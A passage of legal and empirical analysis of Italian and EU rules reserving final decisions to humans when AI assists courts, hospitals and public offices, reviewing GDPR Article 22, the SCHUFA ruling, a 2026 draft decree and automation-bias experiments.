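| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as courts, public benefits and triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
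| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

According to the preamble, the delay resulted from late technical standards and from states being slow to set up their authorities. The change came so late that Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* still gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the high-risk rules would become fully enforceable.

If a system is on the market before its compliance date, the Act also applies to it only after a significant change in design. The European Union extends this to later copies of the same model. A private clinic could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 X-ray program in 2031 without Article 14 ever having applied to it. Public authorities have the 2030 deadline, but it is unclear whether this covers a program sold to both public and private hospitals.

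Until then, the main European duty under the Act is Article 4, on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding as far as possible. They now need not guarantee any particular level for any individual, so a hospital could comply by offering its radiologists a course even if they do not retain what it taught.

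Article 86 of the Act lets people ask a deployer to explain the role that a system listed in Annex III played in a decision that harms them. The Omnibus did not postpone this right, but an applicant who relied on it today would probably lose, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed and the exclusion of older systems covers the whole Act.

The three Italian rules reserving final decisions to humans therefore matter most during this gap, together with the older law on administrative acts, judgments and medical liability. At the European level, an older data protection rule has the most immediate force.

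### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data.

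The word "solely" lets an organisation avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the machine proposes. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). The credit agency SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her data. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that only the lenders made decisions.

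The Court disagreed and interpreted "decision" broadly enough to cover a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If the lender's refusal counted as the only decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give, and SCHUFA could reply that it had made no decision. An Italian applicant faces a similar problem when the official who signs a refusal cannot explain the program's result.

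The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", so the threshold remains uncertain. The case also involved two separate companies, whereas an Italian official usually works for the same office that runs the program, so it is uncertain whether the ruling covers that situation. The reasoning probably still applies, because the applicant loses the same protection in either case. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted before *SCHUFA* support this view by requiring meaningful human involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

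### An official, a doctor and a judge who usually agree

Suppose an official who handles disability allowances confirms 98 of every 100 refusals that a program proposes. That rate alone does not prove that the program is making the decisions, since those 98 refusals may have been right.

Whether the official really makes the decisions should be judged by what happens when the program is wrong. Evidence that would help includes how long each file stayed open, whether the official read the medical certificate, and whether the two reversals came from that reading or from applicants' complaints. If the official simply adopts the program's proposals, the decisions are automated, and the office needs a law that authorises this. Article 14 of Law 132 does not, because it allows AI only a supporting role.

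The GDPR also provides penalties that Law 132 lacks. The privacy authority can fine the office, up to €20 million for breaches of people's data protection rights, and an applicant can claim compensation. But compensation requires actual damage, so an applicant who was correctly refused may get nothing.

The case of Paolo's radiologist is harder because a report of "normal" is not obviously a decision in the legal sense. But it can determine whether a patient receives further tests, which is significant enough on any sensible reading. A radiologist who studies each film is not drawing strongly on the program, even if they agree with it 95 times in 100, but one who reads the word "normal" and signs probably is. The hospital would then need either a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects Paolo's rights, or his explicit consent, for which a general consent to the X-ray would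 not be enough.

The GDPR also covers more than Article 7 here, because it does not depend on the professional's title. If the nurse always accepted the program's suggestions, Lucia could argue that the program set her triage code, without first having to show that a doctor should have made the decision.

Protection is much weaker when a judge makes the decision. The GDPR applies to civil courts, but the privacy authority may not supervise them when they act in their judicial capacity. The Italian privacy code also makes the Article 22 rights subject to each court's procedural rules. If Carla's judge asked a chatbot who should win and adopted the answer, the *SCHUFA* reasoning would fit well in principle. But Carla would have to raise it on appeal without evidence of the judge's prompts, and the appellant in Oristano lost for lack of the same evidence.

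The GDPR does not cover criminal courts and police when they investigate or prosecute crimes. Legislative Decree 51 of 2018, which implements a separate EU directive, similarly bans harmful decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law authorises them. Article 22 of the GDPR does not protect companies either.

The more serious limit of *SCHUFA* concerns the type of output. The judgment works well when an official approves a machine's proposals, but not when software shapes the facts before anyone makes a proposal. A credit score points directly to a result. A chronology that records "defect discovered" on 2 November does not look like a decision about Carla, but it could lose her the case.

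### The draft decree of June 2026

Italy's government has drafted a decree that could have made the three reservations more precise. The Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) contains the draft, government act no. 421, and its explanatory report. The Council of Ministers approved the draft in a preliminary examination on 10 June (Consiglio dei Ministri, *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026*, 2026), and Diritto Bancario (2026) warned that the text could still change.

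The government sent the draft to the Senate on 3 July and asked for an urgent examination, although the privacy authority, AgID, the cybersecurity agency and the conference of regions and municipalities had not yet given their opinions. The papers show some haste, as the draft has 51 articles according to the explanatory report and 53 according to the accompanying technical report.

It is unclear whether the government has since adopted and published the decree. A companion decree on police use and liability took effect on 30 September, so this one may well have followed, perhaps with different wording.

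For hospitals, courts and public offices, the draft decree mainly adds training. Article 48 would add AI to health professionals' compulsory continuing education, and a national commission would have six months to set the percentage of hours devoted to it. The courses would cover how the systems work, the law, and professional responsibility. The rule reserving decisions to doctors is still the one in Article 7 of Law 132. Il Sole 24 Ore presented the decree as establishing "one clear rule", that algorithms support professionals and do not replace them, but Article 48 contains no such rule.

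In the courts, Article 44 would require training on prompting, the limits of the tools and the reservation in Article 15. Staff who use high-risk systems would also learn the skills that Article 26 of the AI Act requires of overseers. The explanatory report describes the Ministry of Justice as the deployer of the systems used in courts. The Ministry would therefore have to keep the logs of tools that judges use, despite the CSM's opposition to profiling magistrates, and the draft does not address this consequence.

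Article 30 of the draft provides for sandboxes to test AI for judicial activity and requires consulting the Ministry of Justice, but it does not mention the CSM, repeating an omission in Law 132.

The decree provides the least for public administration. Article 39 makes the minister for public administration responsible for coordinating recruitment and training, and for promoting AI to simplify and speed up procedures. It does not require an officer to open a file, record a check or explain why they accepted a program's output. The provisions on health and justice create no such duty either, and Article 51 rules out new public spending on any of these provisions.

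Article 46 would allow the fair-pay rules for professionals to take account of the risk class of the AI system they use, because riskier systems demand more checking and more responsibility, according to the explanatory report. This is sensible, since somebody has to pay for the time that careful checking takes, but it would not help salaried radiologists or municipal officers.

### The employee's stronger protection

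The draft's clearest rule on human decisions concerns employment. Under Article 40, an employer may not hire, discipline or dismiss someone, or change the terms of their job, based solely on automated processing by an AI system. A person exercising "effective and autonomous power" must make the final decision. Workers who ask must receive intelligible reasons, including the main parameters and any influence AI had on the decision. A dismissal that breaches the ban on solely automated decisions is void.

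If a warehouse program marks a worker as unproductive and a manager signs the dismissal without checking whether the worker had been ill, the manager has arguably not exercised their power to decide. If a court agreed, the worker would normally be entitled to their job back, with lost pay. Law 132 gives no equivalent remedy to patients, litigants or benefit applicants.

The word "effective" is the important addition, because it gives courts a reason to examine what the manager did. The explanatory report says that the manager must be able to re-examine the basis of the program's assessment and depart from that assessment, giving adequate reasons. Requiring reasons only for disagreement could backfire by giving managers an incentive to agree with the program. This requirement appears only in the explanatory report, and the final text would be better without it.

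Article 40 might have helped Anna, since a transfer changes the terms of a job. But the program that assigned teachers was probably not AI. The explanatory report also describes the rule as governing relations between private parties, although the article refers to employers in general.

### Fines for the system, not for the signature

The draft gives national authorities the power to enforce the AI Act. The cybersecurity agency would be the general supervisor and work with the existing product authorities on medical devices. The privacy authority would supervise high-risk systems used in the courts. It could examine the judge's tool, but the AI Act bars it from interfering with judicial activity. Anyone who believed an organisation had broken the Act could complain to the competent authority, giving patients and benefit applicants a new way to raise complaints.

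The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million for a breach of Article 26 or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. In minor cases, the Italian authorities could instead order the organisation to stop the breach, or they could publish a statement naming it. According to the Senato della Repubblica papers, individuals with duties of their own would face half the normal range of fines, and people who merely work for or run an offending company would face none. A doctor with a private practice might therefore pay a reduced fine, while an employed radiologist would pay nothing. The explanatory report counts public authorities among the deployers but does not specify whether they would pay fines.

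These penalties apply to breaches of the AI Act. The draft sets no penalty for a doctor, official or judge who breaches Articles 7, 14 or 15 of Law 132 by letting a machine decide. Until the European duties apply, the authorities also have few oversight requirements to enforce for high-risk systems. The same problem may affect the new crime of omitting required human oversight, since a prosecutor would first have to show that a law already required it.

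## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

The three Italian reservations and the European oversight duties assume that a person with the last word will catch many of the machine's errors. This is hard to check in a single case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, concludes that for now only expert testimony can prove that a machine's output unduly influenced a reviewer. Proof is difficult partly because people may disagree about what the right decision was. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using cases with known answers.

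The American scholar Ben Green questioned the assumption in 2022, before Italy adopted it. He reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask. He also thought the policies could do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty tool look acceptable and shifts the blame to the official who uses it. He wanted agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it. Law 132 does not require this, but researchers have since produced a good deal of relevant evidence.

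### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the most cited experiment on automation bias in medicine, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a standard score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists saw a suggested score that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists at every level of experience scored about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, this fell to 19.8% for inexperienced, 24.8% for moderately experienced and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

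The AI product was fictitious, and no hospital would knowingly buy one that was wrong on 30% of images. It is unclear whether the experiment overstates or understates how often readers would miss the AI's errors in practice. Frequent errors should make readers more suspicious, so they might miss a larger share when errors are rare. But the readers knew that no patient would suffer, and may have taken less care than usual.

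*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more recent trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. In summer 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of all their cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with sound advice.

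The average for the misled group includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If these doctors did as well as the other group on those three, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with bad advice. Even that figure may overstate how well they checked the advice, because they didn't have to use the chatbot. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it, so some of the correct diagnoses probably came from doctors who never saw the chatbot's wrong diagnosis.

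This matters for Italy because Law 132 and the draft decree of June 2026 rely heavily on training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so training may have helped, but it did not make the doctors safe.

AI advice, whether good or bad, seems to affect inexperienced doctors most. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a study of blood disorders, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Much of that improvement disappeared when the suggestions were biased. Article 7 gives the decision to the doctor regardless of experience.

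### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a program that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first asked 528 Italians and Germans to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay or keep money lent to them. The researchers then used the results to train programs to predict who would be a productive employee or a reliable borrower. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" programs used neither characteristic.

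In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, and others had advice from either a fair or a generic program. Their pay depended partly on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told those advised by the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

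Professionals given the generic program followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Those working alone somewhat favoured women, but those with the generic program discriminated against women and against Italians. The fair program removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

The professionals often rejected the program's advice, though its bias still affected their choices. Even when the advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

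This experiment suggests that frequent disagreement with the software is weak evidence of effective oversight. Officials need to overrule the recommendations that are wrong, and in this experiment the professionals' overrides partly followed their own preferences.

Participants took part online for a few euros, and nobody lost a real job or loan. The generic program predicted results more accurately than the fair one (about 92% against 85%), so those who followed it were not misjudging its performance. Participants had a financial reason to discriminate, as an employer might. The 13 interviewed later put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

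### Judges with risk scores

The evidence on judges is more reassuring, but it mostly concerns a kind of tool Italian courts do not use. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail first. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 such cases. In a random half, the judge received a recommendation from a scoring system that uses age and criminal history to predict missed court dates and new offences.

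The results are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a person kept in jail would have done if released. Random assignment gets around this because both groups should contain the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature. If the judge releases fewer of these people in one group, the judge must have demanded bail from more of them. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in error rates between the groups without knowing either rate.

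The judge's decisions matched the system's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 76% when the judge had. The judge's error rate did not change noticeably. Following every recommendation would have been worse, mainly because the system recommended bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. But the judge's overrides were not reliably correct. These are interim data from one county.

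Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find a similar pattern in *Man and Machine*, their review of mostly American research on risk scores. The scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, judges often override them, and there is no sign of over-reliance. In one of the studies, the recommendations lost influence over time. This is the best available answer to the fear that judges will approve whatever the scores recommend.

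This evidence is harder to apply to Copilot. A risk score is a single number on a question judges already have views about, but they may have no independent view to compare with a summary or draft. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi exclude document drafting and legal research from their review.

### Pakistani judges with a chatbot

The largest experiment with generative AI in the courts took place in Pakistan and is described in *Courts of Tomorrow*. Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann built an assistant called JudgeGPT and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. One had the assistant and training tailored to it, another had the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third had only the general training. The system helped judges clear large backlogs, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

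Tailored training led judges to use the assistant much more than general training did. Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports averages of 56 log-ins and 212 prompts after tailored training, compared with 10 log-ins and 25 prompts after general training. Judges with tailored training also asked fewer broad legal questions, which are more likely to produce invented answers, and were more likely to decide the case themselves and use AI only to write up their reasons.

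In about a fifth of all requests, users still asked JudgeGPT to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own. In Italy, many of those requests would probably fall outside the uses that the CSM permits.

The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later one better 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Two experienced lawyers who examined 90 pairs agreed with the model on 70.6% of them and with each other on 73%. These results suggest that the written judgments improved modestly. The comparison does not measure how often judges noticed an invented precedent or a missing fact, and a rule like Article 15 depends on judges noticing such errors.

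### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A doctor can correct the software only if they can still do the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

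The 19 doctors were all very experienced. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. At 6 percentage points, it is about three-quarters the size of the 8.1-point gain that earlier randomised trials had found when doctors used the software.

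Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software was introduced, from 795 to 1,382, so overwork rather than the software may explain why doctors missed growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, which suggests that the doctors mainly missed less dangerous growths.

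A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the before and after rates were about equal. The experienced doctors' rate stayed at about 27–28% throughout. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

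Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Italian hospitals that buy such software will mostly keep it, so their doctors will be in the same position as the Polish ones. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but so far only one study supports it.

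### An illustrative office with 10,000 files

These invented figures show what the findings could mean for a public office. A program proposes decisions on 10,000 applications and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. An official reviews every file and catches 30% of the errors, correcting 150 decisions and signing the other 350 wrong ones.

| Share of errors caught | Errors corrected | Wrong decisions signed |
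|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 450 |
| 30% | 150 | 350 |
| 60% | 300 | 200 |
| 90% | 450 | 50 |

A 30% catch rate is a fairly moderate assumption. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the radiologists in the 2023 experiment gave the right score 20% to 45% of the time, depending on experience, and the Pakistani doctors were right in about 62% of cases. Officials reading invoices have an easier task than the radiologists, but they usually have much less time than the Pakistani doctors, who had more than 12 minutes per case.

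Reviewing all the files takes 167 hours at one minute each, 500 hours at three minutes, and 1,667 hours at ten minutes, which is about one person's working year. If spending ten minutes instead of three raised the catch rate from 30% to 60%, the office would spend 1,167 more hours to correct 150 more errors, or nearly eight hours per additional error. That time is well spent when the error costs a baker €10,000, but not when it concerns a parking permit.

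The office could also spend more time on each refusal than on each approval. Suppose 2,000 of the proposals are refusals and the errors are evenly spread, so 100 people face a wrongful refusal. At three minutes per file and a 30% catch rate, 70 of them are still wrongly refused. If the official instead spends ten minutes on each refusal and one minute on each approval, the total review time falls slightly, to 467 hours. If the catch rates are then 60% for refusals and 10% for approvals, only 40 people are wrongly refused, but wrongful approvals rise from 280 to 360. The liability rules for officials encourage them to spend more time on each approval than on each refusal.

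So far, the example assumes that the official never wrongly changes a correct proposal. If they do this to 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, they add 190 errors to the 350 they missed. The total is then 540, which is more than the office would have made without any review.

More generally, let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct proposals that the reviewer wrongly changes. The share of wrong final decisions is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*. Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. In the example, the official can wrongly change at most 1.6% of the correct proposals before review adds more errors than it removes. If a better program is wrong only 1% of the time and the official still corrects 30% of its errors, the limit falls to 0.3%.

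### When the last word costs accuracy

This arithmetic is the basis of a serious objection to Articles 7, 14 and 15. As programs improve, a person who can overrule them has fewer errors to correct and more chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A rule that always gives that person the final decision could then cause more mistakes than it prevents.

There is some evidence for this in medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, for written diagnostic cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with access had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, which is not a meaningful difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Models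 have improved greatly since then, so the gap on such tests could well be wider today.

Doctors may also have learned to use the models better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks. It also cites other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have AI training or the tool is part of a joint workflow.

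The Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women is the strongest evidence that doctors and AI can work well together in practice. Half the women had the usual breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, AI software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers without a significant rise in false alarms, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Later results showed no increase in cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

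MASAI is consistent with the 2023 mammography experiment. Wrong advice can badly mislead a radiologist even if the software helps on average, because real software is wrong much less often than the simulated product was. The trial does not settle the accuracy objection, because radiologists decided in both groups and it therefore cannot show whether the software alone would have done better or worse.

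In bail cases, whether a program does better than a judge depends on the program. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation on American data in which following an algorithm could have reduced offences and missed court dates by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. In Wisconsin, both the scoring system and a large language model did worse than the judge. The objection to reserving decisions to humans is therefore strong for particular tasks and tools, but it does not justify a general preference for machines.

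### Accountability and the right to be heard

Defenders of the reservation can reply that a decision about someone's rights needs more than a low error rate. The person affected should be able to put their case to someone who can change the outcome and is accountable for it. An official can be dismissed, ordered to pay compensation or questioned by a court of auditors, but a program cannot. An applicant rejected by a program that is more accurate than an official may still have a fair complaint if nobody would hear their case.

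Listening to the person a decision concerns can also improve accuracy, but most of these experiments cannot measure this. In the diagnostic trials, someone had already selected and written down the relevant facts. A real patient may mention a symptom only when the doctor asks a second time, and the baker knows that 11/02 means 11 February. One of the American bail studies supports this. A minority of its 62 judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse also had extra information, but gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address.

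In court, people may also disagree about what counts as an error. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent closely and was little affected by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy had swayed the judges. Some lawyers would say the model did better, while others would say it missed part of the purpose of judging.

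This reply is convincing for contested judgments and discretionary refusals, where the person affected has something to add or the law requires an evaluation. It does not justify having an official quickly confirm all 10,000 files, because the official would press a button without hearing any of the applicants. Manganaro supports letting applicants contest the program's findings before the decision, which would better protect the right to be heard, especially if an official had an hour for each person who objects.

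### Conditions under which review improves

A natural remedy for automation bias is to have people judge before they see the advice, so that they have a view of their own to compare with it. In a laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. This suggests that first opinions are quite stable, which helps when the advice is wrong but hurts when it is right. Training moved the Pakistani judges towards deciding first, so professionals can learn the habit. There is fair evidence that deciding first protects independence, but still little evidence that it makes final decisions more accurate. It also saves little time, because the person does the whole job before seeing the advice.

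None of these experiments tested whether more time per file improves decisions, though it seems likely to. The possible effect of overwork in the Polish colonoscopy study is only weak evidence that it would. More time alone is not enough, since bad advice still misled the Pakistani doctors, who had more than 12 minutes per case. The design of the tool can also help reviewers use the same time better. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool that gives court staff a recommendation on each legal requirement, quotes the passages that support it, and flags the cases most likely to contain errors. A reviewer can check a quotation in seconds, but this does not help if the tool overlooked a different passage.

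The evidence for feedback is stronger, though mostly indirect. In one laboratory study, members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial risk tool when they learned after each case whether they had been right. In studies without such feedback, people did considerably worse. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the program's, had been correct. Real offices have the same problem, because officials learn nothing from a wrongful refusal if the applicant does not appeal. An office could create feedback by mixing old files with known answers into the caseload and telling officials afterwards which errors they missed.

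Audits of overrides can show whose disagreements with the software are useful. The study of 62 bail judges did this with court records, and Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides to detect overseers' own biases. The evidence that audits can tell good reviewers from bad ones is reasonably strong, but no experiment in this section tested whether reviewers improve after an audit. Audits of judges would also face the CSM's opposition to profiling individual magistrates.

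An audit limited to overrides would miss the errors that matter most for automation bias, which occur when an official accepts a wrong proposal. To find them, the office in the example would also have to re-examine a random sample of accepted files. If it checked 400 carefully, it should find about 14 wrong decisions, enough to estimate roughly how many others its officials had signed.
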